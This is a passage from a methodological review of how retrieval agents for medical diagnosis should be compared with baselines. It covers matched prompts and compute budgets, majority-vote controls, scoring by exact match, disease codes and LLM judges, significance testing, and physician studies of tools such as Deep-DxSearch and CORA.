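| Full pipeline | A combination of these methods and image captions | 30.8% | 55.1% |

The word-frequency classifier, one of the oldest kinds of text-sorting program, did best on both measures. A new agent should beat it on these cases before its developers credit the agent's reasoning or choice of searches.

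The full pipeline was much more accurate when the training set had more patients with the same disease. It ranked the correct disease first in 35.9% of cases when there were 10 to 49 such patients, but in only 3.9% when there were one to four.

However, showing the system similar past cases didn't always help. When Islam and colleagues added excerpts from training cases to the reranking step, the share of cases in which the correct disease ranked first fell from 30.8% to 28.2%. They suggest that the excerpts made competing diseases look more alike, but they haven't tested this. Past cases did help Deep-DxSearch and DeepRare, but the methods differ too much to attribute the contrast to how the data was split.

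Leakage may also affect these scores, because Islam and colleagues don't describe removing disease names from the case descriptions. If most descriptions named the disease, BM25 would probably have ranked it first in far more than 15% of cases. None of the ZebraMap methods simply copies the nearest patient's diagnosis, so that baseline is missing here too. Zheng and colleagues could run it with their existing matching tool and patient database, without training another model.

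## How should models, prompts and computing budgets be matched?

Two systems can search the same clean corpus and still differ in model, instructions, training and computation. A researcher has to keep six things equal, or change them one at a time, before attributing a difference to retrieval or training.

| What to match | What goes wrong if it differs |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | A stronger model looks like a better method |
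| Training cases | Familiarity with one hospital's patients looks like skill at searching |
| Tuning effort, including prompts | One method gets its best settings and the other gets its first |
| Training compute | Longer practice looks like a better reward |
| Answer-time compute | Extra attempts look like better evidence |
| Helper models | A small agent gets credit for a large model's work |

Published comparisons often change several factors at once. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, make this point about medical multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model exchange messages. Such systems usually generate more answers, read more text and use different prompts than a single model. They also usually add a supervising model, and some add retrieval.

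### Prompts and tuning

The systems being compared should use the same base model at the same reasoning setting. In emergency-department tasks, *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026) found that agent workflows helped medical models and models that don't reason before answering, but often made the output of reasoning models less relevant. The highest reasoning setting is not always the strongest baseline. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of agents in online consultations, found that more reasoning effort could raise costs without making the results more reliable.

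Each model should have the same chance to reason, but the prompts can differ, since a model without tools has no use for instructions about them. Zheng and colleagues didn't give their direct-inference baseline the same chance. A fairer prompt would ask the baseline to weigh the findings, compare possible diseases and then list up to five in the same format.

A poorly matched prompt can stop a model from answering. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) used AgentClinic, a simulation in which the model questions a patient before diagnosing. MedGemma never reached a diagnosis within the limit of 20 exchanges. On one set of cases with images, GPT-4.1 failed to give a diagnosis more than 93% of the time. Such scores are weak evidence of what a model knows, so researchers should report unanswered cases separately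 and try to fix the prompt before using the model as a baseline.

The same study shows how much a better prompt can raise an agent's score. The open-source agent system OpenManus, running on Meta's Llama-4, scored 48.1% on AgentClinic's MedQA cases, while Llama-4 alone scored 51.4%. A prompt written for a physician's assistant raised OpenManus's score to 56.5%, and encouraging tool use raised it to 60.3%. The prompt added 8.4 points, nearly as much as the final version's 8.9-point lead over Llama-4 alone. A researcher would have to give Llama-4 an equally good prompt before crediting that lead to the agent's design.

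Researchers should also tune training settings separately for each method, much as Jeong and colleagues chose prompts separately for each model, because settings that suit a complicated reward may not suit a simple one. Each method should get the same number of trial runs on validation cases.

Researchers should not use the test cases to choose settings, because the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 40%, and a researcher tries each on a different set of 200 cases. On average, the highest score will be about 45%. The effect is smaller when all ten prompts are tried on the same cases, but a baseline tried with only one prompt is still at a disadvantage.

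### The large model behind a small agent

Deep-DxSearch uses a helper model to summarise long documents for its agents. According to the revised version's supplement, the helper is Qwen-3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters and ran on four Nvidia H200 processors. The smallest agent has 7 billion parameters, so the helper accounts for about 97% of the parameters in that system.

The helper receives the agent's query and a retrieved document, and lists up to ten relevant facts, or returns "no reference" if it finds none. Its instructions don't include the patient's full description, so it can't simply make the diagnosis. But it removes irrelevant text, which smaller models often fail to ignore, and it might add facts from its own memory despite being instructed to extract them from the document.

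In the first version's ablation, removing the summariser lowered accuracy by 5.21 points on common diseases and 5.61 on rare ones, so a fair comparison has to account for which baselines had it.

| System | Did it have the summariser? |
| --- | --- |
| Direct inference | No, it had no documents |
| Fine-tuned model without retrieval | No, it had no documents |
| Prompted retrieval | Probably, since it used the same corpus and instructions |
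| Target-only agent | Yes, according to the ablation |
| Full agent | Yes |
| MedRAG and MAC | Probably not, since they ran on their developers' own code |

The target-only agent must have included the summariser, although Zheng and colleagues say only that it had the same environment as the full agent. This follows from the ablation results, in which the target-only agent scored 30.36% on common diseases. Subtracting 5.21 points for the summariser and then applying the remaining changes in order gives 15.58%, exactly the score of the untrained model without retrieval.

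The comparison between the two trained agents is fair in this respect, but the comparisons with direct inference and fine-tuning are not, because the agent had both a corpus and a much larger model to read it. To measure the larger model's contribution, researchers could have the agent's own base model write the summaries. They should also have Qwen-3-235B diagnose the cases itself, because a hospital that has to run the larger model anyway would want to know whether it needs the smaller one.

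### Training budgets

For reinforcement learning, the main part of the training budget is

cases × sampled answers per case × tokens per answer.

Researchers should also report the number of retrieval calls and the tokens that helper models process.

The first version of Deep-DxSearch worked through 204,800 cases over its 800 training steps, counting repeats. If the agent made eight attempts at each case and used 4,800 tokens per attempt, it would use about 7.9 billion tokens in total. If the summariser also read 6,000 tokens of documents per attempt, it would process another 9.8 billion. The summariser could then use more computation than the agent during training, especially since it uses more per token.

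Two agents trained for the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computing. By the end of training, the full agent was taking nearly twice as many actions per case as the target-only agent. If token use is proportional to actions, the target-only agent would use only about 55% as many tokens per attempt at that point. Researchers could train the target-only agent for longer, or compare the two agents when they have used the same number of tokens.

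*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this kind of comparison, though it uses general-knowledge questions. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 14,000 questions in every condition, with five attempts per question and the same corpus, retriever and training budget. They changed only how the reward credited retrieved evidence. The best reward rule raised the average score from 51.25 to 54.34, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The researchers consulted the same test sets during development, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but differences in training data or corpus can't explain it.

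Fine-tuning is harder to match because it needs far less computation. Three passes through 20,000 cases of 500 tokens each use 30 million tokens, about 1/260 of the number in the reinforcement learning example. Repeating the cases until the totals matched would mostly make the model memorise them. It makes more sense to give both methods the same labelled cases, train each until its accuracy on validation cases stops improving, and report how much computation each used.

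The labelled cases should include any patient cases in the searchable database, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' study, so that both systems can benefit from those patients' diagnoses.

### Twelve answers and a vote

An agent also does more computation for each new patient. Suppose it uses 4,800 tokens per case and a direct answer uses 400. The direct baseline can then answer twelve times with the same number of tokens. The software samples these answers with some randomness, merges different names for the same disease, and ranks the diseases by how many answers name them. If seven answers name Addison's disease and five name depression, Addison's disease ranks first.

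Voting helps only when the model already favors the right answer. If the right answer is Addison's disease, and the model gives it 60% of the time and depression 40%, a majority vote over twelve answers is right about 75% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the percentages are reversed, the vote is right only about 25% of the time. An agent that beats the vote has therefore gained something that repeated guessing can't provide, although longer reasoning might.

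The two budgets don't have to match exactly. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for unequal ones. To show that an agent's design helps, the agent has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much computation. A baseline that does as well with no more computation is enough to show that the design doesn't help. In our example, beating a vote of fifteen would count in the agent's favor, and losing to a vote of five would count against it. Beating a vote of five or losing to a vote of fifteen would be inconclusive.

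The number of direct answers in a fair vote also depends on what the researcher matches, such as tokens, cost or time. The table uses hypothetical token counts and prices: the agent reads 3,600 tokens and writes 1,200, a direct answer reads 200 and writes 200, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. The times come from the revised Deep-DxSearch paper, in which a case takes 31.78 seconds with the full pipeline and 10.15 seconds without tools.

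| What is equal | Direct answers allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens, without the helper | 12 |
| Tokens, with 6,000 read by the helper | 27 |
| Money, without the helper | 8 |
| Time, with one answer after another | 3 |

Tokens are the best unit for explaining why one method beats another on the same base model. Money is better when the models differ in size or one system has a large helper model, because a token from a larger model usually costs more. Time matters most when a doctor is waiting. An extra 22 seconds is trivial for a rare-disease referral but may matter in an emergency. The table's limit of three answers applies only if they are generated one after another, and a hospital with spare processors could generate many at once. An agent often can't run its searches at once, because later searches depend on earlier results.

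A hospital should add the cost of training, spread over the patients who benefit. Training that costs $20,000 adds 20 cents per patient if 100,000 patients benefit, but $20 if only 1,000 do. If an agent can order tests, the tests may cost far more than the computation. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) therefore want benchmarks to count unnecessary tests, procedures and referrals.

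Equal budgets can handicap a method that needs more computation. An agent limited to 400 tokens, for example, could barely search at all. It is therefore better to raise the baseline's budget than to cut the agent's, and to test both at several budgets. If the vote stops improving after four answers while the agent improves with every search, the agent's ability to use more computation is a real advantage for a hospital that can afford the larger budget.

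### Studies that compared costs

Outside medicine, many reported gains from multi-agent systems disappear against a stronger baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model and the study also reported a baseline with repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did no better than that baseline. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than those baselines.

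One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer scored 67.0%, a debate among five copies of the model scored 71.5%, and a simple vote over five answers scored 74.7%. The debate looks useful if it is compared only with the single answer. The vote used the five answers that the copies gave before debating, so it must have needed less computation than the full debate. If the prompt and each reply are equally long, and each copy reads the other four replies before answering again, the whole debate uses as many tokens as 20 single answers.

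*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents' messages are derived from information that a single model could have read in full, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the original. The argument assumes an ideal reader, and a real model may still benefit from a good summary. It also doesn't apply to retrieval, because a past patient's record can contain facts found in neither the new patient's description nor the model's memory. The failures of debate therefore justify adding voting baselines to retrieval studies, but they don't show that retrieval will fail too.

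In medicine, *ClinicalAgents* (2026) compared a multi-agent system with a voting baseline, both using GPT-5.2. The baseline ran a fixed sequence of steps seven times and took a vote. The agent system scored higher, averaging 0.511 against about 0.458, and used only about 22% as many tokens. Going from three votes to seven raised the baseline's score by just 0.001, so more votes would probably not have brought it level with the agent system. The test doesn't show which part of the agent system helped, and the baseline might have scored higher if it had used its extra tokens for something other than voting.

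Liu and colleagues didn't give the base model a larger budget, so their results are harder to interpret. On the MedQA cases, their best agent used 168,957 tokens per case and Llama-4 used 14,576. The agent's 8.9-point lead was not statistically significant. On 862 difficult multiple-choice questions, OpenManus scored significantly higher than Llama-4 (30.3% versus 23.2%) but used about 106 times as many tokens. A vote over ten Llama-4 answers would have used about a tenth as many tokens as OpenManus.

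Some studies include a vote over only a few attempts. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared multi-agent systems with a vote over three reasoning attempts. Three attempts can't match the amount of computing used by every such system. On MedQA, the five systems tested in *ConfAgents* (2025) differed about fourfold in total tokens and nearly eightfold in processing time. ColaCare used the most tokens, but MedAgent took the longest, so giving the systems equal token budgets would not have made their processing times equal.

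Agents show larger gains on broader clinical tasks. *MedBench v4* (2025) reports that agent systems scored substantially higher than the same base models in plain chat, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the agents' design from that of their extra computation. *Ascent* (2026) found that agents analyzing clinical databases beat a fixed pipeline by 26.7 points on one database format and 20.4 on another. On the first format, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 made about three times as many calls as the pipeline and took more than twice as long. Voting might not have helped the pipeline much, because an agent can see that a database query has failed and correct it. Diagnosis from a fixed description offers fewer chances to notice and correct errors in this way.

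### The full experiment

A complete experiment would test every combination of three kinds of retrieval and four kinds of training, using one base model and one set of cases. "Run" marks the conditions Zheng and colleagues have reported.

| | No training | Fine-tuning | Target-only reward | Process reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | Run | Run | Missing | No search to reward |
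| Single-pass retrieval | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Agentic retrieval | Run | Missing | Run | Run |

Most of the missing conditions are easy to set up. Developers can fine-tune an agent by training the model to imitate the untrained agent's successful searches. They can add a process reward to single-pass retrieval by having the model write one query and rewarding it if the results include a patient with the right diagnosis.

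Each comparison in the next table changes one part of the design.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- |
| Single-pass retrieval against none, without training | The value of the fetched text |
| Agentic against single-pass retrieval, without training | The value of choosing further searches |
| Fine-tuning against no training, without retrieval | What the model learns from labelled cases |
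| Target-only reward against fine-tuning, without retrieval | The effect of learning from rewards instead of given answers |
| Agentic retrieval against none, both with target-only reward | The value of retrieval to a trained model |
| Target-only reward against fine-tuning, both with agentic retrieval | The effect of trial and reward instead of imitation |
| Process reward against target-only reward, both with agentic retrieval | The value of rewarding the search |

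The missing condition without retrieval is the one needed to complete the two-by-two comparison described earlier.

If one condition uses less computation per case than the other, it should also be tested with a vote over repeated answers that uses the larger budget. Another control would replace the retrieved records with irrelevant ones of the same length, to separate the effect of the records' content from that of a longer prompt. But irrelevant text can lower accuracy, so this control may make the relevant records look more useful than they are.

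A modest laboratory could start with four conditions on a model with 4 to 7 billion parameters: direct inference, single-pass retrieval, fine-tuning without retrieval, and fine-tuning with retrieved patients in the prompt. Only the last two need training, and short patient records don't need a summariser. During training, the retriever must leave out each patient's own record, or the model will learn to copy the diagnosis. This experiment would show whether retrieval still helps once a model has learned from the same cases, but not whether a model can learn to search.

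To test that, the laboratory could use a target-only reward instead of fine-tuning, and an agent instead of single-pass retrieval. An experiment the size of Huang and colleagues' study would probably be manageable, since one pass through their 14,000 questions takes 70,000 attempts per condition, compared with about 1.6 million in the Deep-DxSearch example above.

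## How should diagnoses be scored and differences tested?

A well-matched experiment can still give misleading results if the scoring favours one system or the test has too few patients. Free-text diagnoses are hard to score because one disease can have several names and some answers are only partly right.

### Ways to mark an answer

Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it is the recorded name, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Token overlap is the share of words in the recorded diagnosis that also appear in the answer. A third method uses ICD-10, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases, which is arranged as a tree. In Miao and colleagues' version, a program assigns ICD-10 codes to the recorded diagnosis and the answer, then counts the steps between them. The score is 1 − 0.2 × steps, with a minimum of zero. Researchers can also ask a language model or physicians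 to judge the answer.

The table applies the three automatic methods to possible answers for the woman with Addison's disease.

| Answer | Exact match | Token overlap | Disease code | A physician's likely verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addison's disease | 1 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Primary adrenal insufficiency | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right, a synonym |
| Autoimmune Addison's disease | 0 | 1 | 1 | Right, if tests support that cause |
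| Tuberculous Addison's disease | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right disease, perhaps the wrong cause |
| Adrenal insufficiency | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Incomplete, since the pituitary gland could be at fault |
| Cushing's disease | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Wrong |

Disease codes handle synonyms well but can misjudge subtypes. The tuberculous form of adrenal disease scores zero because ICD-10 lists it with infections, far from the other adrenal diseases, while Cushing's disease gets some credit because it is also a hormonal disorder.

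Physicians can make these distinctions, but they may disagree about how specific an answer has to be. Researchers should settle that before anyone sees the answers, for example by deciding whether "adrenal insufficiency" is specific enough.

### Does training teach the recorded wording?

A trained system can score higher just by learning the disease names its source uses. Suppose two systems each identify the right disease in half of all patients. When they are right, the trained system uses the recorded name 95% of the time and the untrained one 60%. Exact-match scoring would give the trained system 47.5% and the untrained one 30%, although they diagnose equally well.

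Miao and colleagues' results suggest that this effect can be large. They trained their C-MIG agent with an exact-match reward for the diagnosis, then scored every system's answers by both exact match and disease code. The averages below weight their four test sets equally.

| System | Familiar source, exact match | Familiar source, disease code | Average of four sets, exact match | Average of four sets, disease code |
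| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-MIG (3B) | 57.4 | 62.4 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 43.1 | 18.6 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 42.9 | 12.2 | 28.3 |

The familiar source covers only 48 diseases, so an agent can easily learn their standard names. Scoring by disease codes instead of exact match cut C-MIG's lead over GPT-5.2 on this source from 37 points to 20. It also put DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead of C-MIG on the average of all four sets. On RJUA, a set of 211 urology consultations, GPT-5.2 scored 8.5 to C-MIG's 10.0 on exact match, but 31.9 to C-MIG's 26.8 on disease codes.

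Wording may not explain the whole change. Scoring by disease code also gives credit for near misses, and the general models may have made more of them. Physicians would have to read the answers to separate synonyms from near misses.

Deep-DxSearch could have a similar advantage, because its training rewards answers that share words with the recorded diagnosis. Scoring test answers as right or wrong removes partial credit for shared words, but the trained agent still benefits if the scoring marks some correct synonyms wrong. This would distort a comparison with an untrained model more than one with a fine-tuned model, which has also learned the recorded names. Zheng and colleagues could check for this by rescoring the saved answers with a method that accepts synonyms.

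### How well do judging models agree with physicians?

Language models used as judges recognise many synonyms and cost far less than physicians. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 19 studies that used such models for diagnosis or screening tasks.

In Fang and colleagues' test of open-ended diagnosis, GPT-5-mini judged the answers that simpler scoring could not resolve. It was given the answer options from the original exam question, but not which one was correct, and chose the option that best described the tested model's diagnosis. Two resident physicians did the same for 70 answers. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 80.7% of ratings (Cohen's kappa 0.72) and with each other on 84.6% (kappa 0.75). Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.

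The judge's ratings therefore agreed with the physicians' almost as closely as the physicians' ratings agreed with each other. But most of its errors were the false matches mentioned earlier, because it rarely missed a valid match.

A lenient judge can change the gap between two systems or reverse their ranking. Suppose system A is right for 50% of patients and system B for 40%, and the judge accepts every right answer. If it also accepts 20% of each system's wrong answers, the scores become 60% and 52%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If it instead accepts 10% of A's wrong answers but 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes longer answers that mention several diseases, B scores higher, 58% to 55%.

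Physicians should therefore check answers from every system in a comparison. Fang and colleagues had physicians do this, partly because GPT-5-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. The physicians agreed with its judgments about as often on its own answers (78.9%) as on other models' (81.0%), but they checked only ten of its own answers, too few to rule out bias.

Language-model judges can also be too strict. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at a Johannesburg hospital. Pairs of specialists agreed on diagnoses for 300 cases, and a jury of three language models used those diagnoses to score answers from 1 to 5. The jury's scores averaged about one point lower than the specialists' scores for the same answers.

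The jury's kappa with the specialists was 0.44 for diagnosis, compared with 0.41 for a second human panel. This shows that even specialists agree only moderately when they grade answers on a five-point scale. The second panel rescored only 30 answers, too few to show that the jury was better.

Bassett and colleagues then adjusted the jury's scores to match the specialists' average. This reduced the difference between the best and worst scores from 29% to 13%. The three jury models ranked the systems in nearly the same order, so the ranking seems more reliable than the size of the gaps.

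Agreement is often higher on narrower tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked several GPT-5.1 judges, including one that found the position of a diagnosis in a list, which top-5 scoring requires. Every judge had an F1 score of at least 0.97.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared a judge with text matching on 128,613 answers to medical image questions with fixed answers. The two agreed 97.9% of the time, and the judge was right in 91.3% of the disagreements that a researcher checked. That researcher was not a clinician, and comparing an answer with a fixed option is easier than deciding whether two disease names mean the same thing.

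Bokov and colleagues recommend checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. They cite a comparison of five judges in which even the best judge reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

### When the recorded diagnosis is doubtful

Even a perfect judge will mark a correct answer wrong if the recorded diagnosis is wrong. For the revised Deep-DxSearch paper, physicians reviewed 108 of the agent's failures on common diseases and 108 on rare ones. They attributed about 40 of the common-disease failures and 15 of the rare-disease failures to debatable recorded diagnoses.

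The agent's top-1 accuracy on common diseases was 42.2%, so it failed in 57.8% of cases. If the reviewed failures were typical, failures with doubtful labels make up about 21% of all common-disease cases and about 7% of all rare-disease cases.

Adding those 21 points to the agent's score would be wrong. A doubtful label doesn't make the agent's answer right, and some of its answers scored as correct may also match doubtful labels. Other systems probably lost points to doubtful labels too.

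Label errors can even raise a trained system's score. If a hospital often records a complication instead of the underlying disease, an agent trained on its records can learn to do the same and be marked correct when tested against them. A fairer review would include successes and failures from every system, without telling reviewers which system gave which answer. Physicians would assess the recorded diagnosis before seeing any system's answer, and researchers would report accuracy with and without the cases where that diagnosis was in doubt.

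Specialists' diagnoses can be wrong too. Bassett and colleagues had their most senior panels re-examine the 20 cases in which the specialists and the language models disagreed most, and reported that the models' diagnoses did better overall. Because they chose the cases for extreme disagreement, the result doesn't show how often the specialists were wrong in general.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

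The revised Deep-DxSearch agent led MAC by 46.3% to 45.1% on Xinhua-Rare's 798 patients. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.463 × 0.537/798 + 0.451 × 0.549/798) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the 1.2-point gap, from −3.7 to 6.1, so the test doesn't show which system is better.

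The lead in the first version was even smaller, at 0.10 percentage points (45.16% to 45.06%). One patient out of 798 changes a score by 0.125 points, which is more than that lead, so at least one of the scores must be an average of several runs or come from a different number of patients.

A paired test is more precise because both systems diagnosed the same patients. McNemar's test counts only the discordant cases, where one system was right and the other wrong. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many there were in Xinhua-Rare. If 20% of cases, or about 160, were discordant, a lead of ten patients would mean that the agent alone was right for 85 and MAC alone for 75. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 43% of the time. The paired standard error would be about 1.6 points, compared with 2.5 unpaired.

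The bootstrap, described earlier, also gives a paired test if the program keeps both systems' results for each patient it draws. If some patients have several hospital stays in the test set, the program should draw patients and include all their stays, because stays from one patient are not independent.

Before running a test, researchers can estimate how many cases it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

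7.85 × share of discordant cases / gap².

For a 5-point gap with 20% discordant cases, this gives 7.85 × 0.20/0.05², or about 628. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives about 625.

| Real gap | Cases needed if 20% are discordant | Cases needed if 40% are discordant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 5 points | 625 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 155 | 310 |

Detecting a real gap of 1.2 points would take about 10,900 patients, even if only 20% of cases were discordant (one system right, the other wrong). Xinhua-Rare is large enough to detect a 5-point gap if 20% of cases are discordant, but not if 40% are.

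RareBench is much smaller, with 277 cases. The quarter used for testing contains about 69, so each case is worth 1.4 points. The first version's score of 70.5% has a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 81%, and the 7.1-point fall after de-duplication represents about five patients. One RareBench patient can change the equally weighted rare-disease average by half a point.

Missing answers complicate a paired test. In Bassett and colleagues' study, the Claude models answered only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the cases it answered, so the averages cover different patients for different models. A fairer comparison would use the cases that both models answered, then repeat the calculation on all cases, counting missing answers as wrong. The first result measures accuracy when both models answer, and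 the second is closer to what a hospital would experience.

### Training luck and many comparisons

Variation between training seeds adds to the uncertainty from the choice of patients. Suppose that retraining an agent with a different random seed changes its accuracy by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers train two agents once each, seed variation alone gives the difference in their accuracy a standard error of 2.1 points. Combined with 1.6 points from the choice of patients, the total standard error is about 2.6 points. Testing more patients can't reduce the total below 2.1, but training each agent five times and averaging the results would reduce it to about 1.8.

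Testing many differences also makes a false positive more likely. The first version of the Deep-DxSearch paper compares the agent with seven other systems on two unfamiliar collections, using top-1 and top-5 accuracy, for a total of 28 comparisons. If all the systems were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 76% chance of at least one result with P < 0.05. The real risk is lower because the comparisons share patients and an agent, but it is well above 5%.

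The best protection against false positives is to choose one main comparison before testing. For a retrieval agent, this could be its top-1 accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital versus that of a fine-tuned model with the same corpus. Researchers can correct the other comparisons with Holm's method, in which the smallest of 28 P values must be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. The 25-point average gain from training on familiar sources would almost certainly remain significant after this correction.

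### What reporting guidelines ask for

Under TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist by Gallifant and colleagues for studies of medical language models, researchers should explain how they compared a model with other models, people or benchmarks. They should also describe their prompts, computing resources and the agreement between human assessors. STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, extends an older one that includes confidence intervals and the reasoning behind the sample size.

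These checklists cover how to report a comparison, but researchers decide what makes it fair. A study could compare a trained agent with an untrained model that had no corpus and a poor prompt, and still meet the requirement to explain its comparison by describing all of this accurately. Journals could also ask researchers to publish every system's answer to every case, where privacy rules allow. Other researchers could then run paired tests and check whether the winner changes when synonyms count as correct.

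## Do doctors diagnose better with a retrieval agent?

An accurate agent helps a doctor only if the doctor accepts its correct suggestions and rejects its wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, the dermatology system described earlier, shows how much accuracy can be lost at this step. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions before and after seeing CORA's answers. The table shows all 736 decisions, with some counts calculated from the published totals.

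| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Copying CORA every time would have given them 87.5%, and always knowing whether to trust their own answer or CORA's would have given them 94.0%. The largest loss came from the 61 decisions in which CORA was right but the physician's final answer was wrong.

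Ratings of a model's answers, such as the blinded dermatology ratings Kim and colleagues collected, can't measure this loss because the raters don't use the answers to make their own diagnoses.

### What should the doctor be compared with?

Researchers can compare doctors who use an agent against unaided doctors, doctors with ordinary reference tools, or doctors with a plain language model. Unaided doctors are the easiest to beat and the least realistic comparison, since a doctor who doesn't recognise a disease will normally look something up.

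A trial of RaDaR shows how much this choice matters. RaDaR is a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on rare-disease cases and answers from memory. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 physicians to internet search alone or internet search with RaDaR. The table shows average accuracy for the 76 who finished.

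| Group | Before any help | With help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet search | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Internet search and RaDaR | 13.3% | 49.4% |

Physicians using RaDaR were 36 points more accurate than they were unaided. But the control group gained 16.5 points using only the internet, so the 21.4-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of RaDaR's benefit.

To isolate the effect of retrieval, researchers need a group of doctors who use the same model without its search tools. Chanda and colleagues had no such group and acknowledge that they can't tell which part of CORA produced the gain. Their model tests suggest that retrieval may have contributed little. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout in the physician study, and retrieval had raised that model's accuracy by only 1.4 points on the larger set from which the physicians' questions came.

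Llama 4 alone would therefore have given almost equally accurate advice. Most of the physicians' 11.8-point gain probably didn't depend on retrieval, unless the citations helped them judge when to trust the answer. Some of the gain may also have come from considering each question a second time.

### Three physicians and 150 cases

Zheng and colleagues tested Deep-DxSearch with three physicians, who had six, eight and more than ten years of experience. The 150 cases were health records with the diagnosis removed. One hundred, half involving common diseases and half rare ones, came from the agent's training sources, and the other 50 came from Xinhua Hospital. The physicians diagnosed the cases unaided, with DeepSeek-R1, and with the agent. The middle row of the table is calculated from the other two.

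| Cases | Unaided | With DeepSeek-R1 | With Deep-DxSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 45.6% | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| 100 from familiar sources | 46.3% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| 50 from Xinhua | 44.0% | 58.7% | 67.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that physicians' diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6% to 69.1% with the agent, a gain of 23.5 points. Physicians gained 15.3 points using DeepSeek-R1 without search, so the agent's advantage over a plain language model was 8.2 points.

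That advantage was about as large on the Xinhua cases as on the familiar ones. This is more encouraging than the benchmark results, though the agent may again have been able to search other Xinhua patients' records.

The published percentages fit 450 answers in each condition, which suggests that all three physicians diagnosed every case three times. The answers therefore come from only three people. If the agent's lead over DeepSeek-R1 were 4 points for one physician, 8 for another and 12 for the third, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead among physicians in general would run from about −2 to 18 points. Measuring how much the benefit varies between doctors would require more physicians, because adding cases would only make each physician's own result more precise.

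Memory is another problem when a physician sees the same patient three times. Zheng and colleagues randomised the order of assistance, so memory shouldn't favour either assistant on average. But a physician who learned the right diagnosis from one assistant may remember it when using the other, which could make the difference between the assistants look too small. If the unaided attempt always came first, memory and extra thought would also make both assistants look more helpful than they were.

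The two assistants also differ in base model and training, and only Deep-DxSearch shows the physician its searches. Deep-DxSearch was far more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmark's familiar sources, so any benefit to physicians may have come from its more accurate diagnoses. Researchers could test whether seeing the evidence helped by giving physicians the agent's diagnoses with the evidence hidden. They could also give physicians a fine-tuned model without a corpus, to test whether an agent that searches is needed.

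The physicians rated the agent higher than DeepSeek-R1 for transparency (4.2 vs. 3.3 out of 5) and clinical usefulness (4.5 vs. 3.2), but lower for time efficiency (2.0 vs. 4.0). Zheng and colleagues attribute the low time rating to the work of reviewing the evidence. However, their scale defines time efficiency by how fast the system responds, and more than 30 seconds counts as low. The agent's full pipeline takes about 32 seconds per case, so its response time alone would give it a low rating.

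In a separate exercise with 110 cases, physicians judged 99.3% of the agent's reasoning steps to be valid or helpful, but only 66.7% of its complete runs to be free from hallucination. The two scales differ, and a slight error in a detail was enough to count against a complete run. Still, a run may contain errors even when each step looks reasonable to a doctor.

### One radiologist with the retrieved evidence

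Wind and colleagues tried to measure the value of retrieved evidence separately from the value of a model's answer. A radiologist with seven years of experience answered their 104 text questions unaided, then again with the reports that their system had prepared for the language models. Correct answers rose from 53 (51%) to 71 (68%) (P = 0.010). On the 65 board-exam questions, accuracy rose from 74% to 85% (P = 0.065).

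The radiologist wasn't given a model's final answer, so the gain can't come from copying one. This is the most direct evidence here that material collected by an automated search can help a doctor. But the reports also contained GPT-4o-mini's analysis of the evidence, which may account for some of the benefit. Giving another group of radiologists the original Radiopaedia pages would help separate the effect of the analysis from that of the retrieved material.

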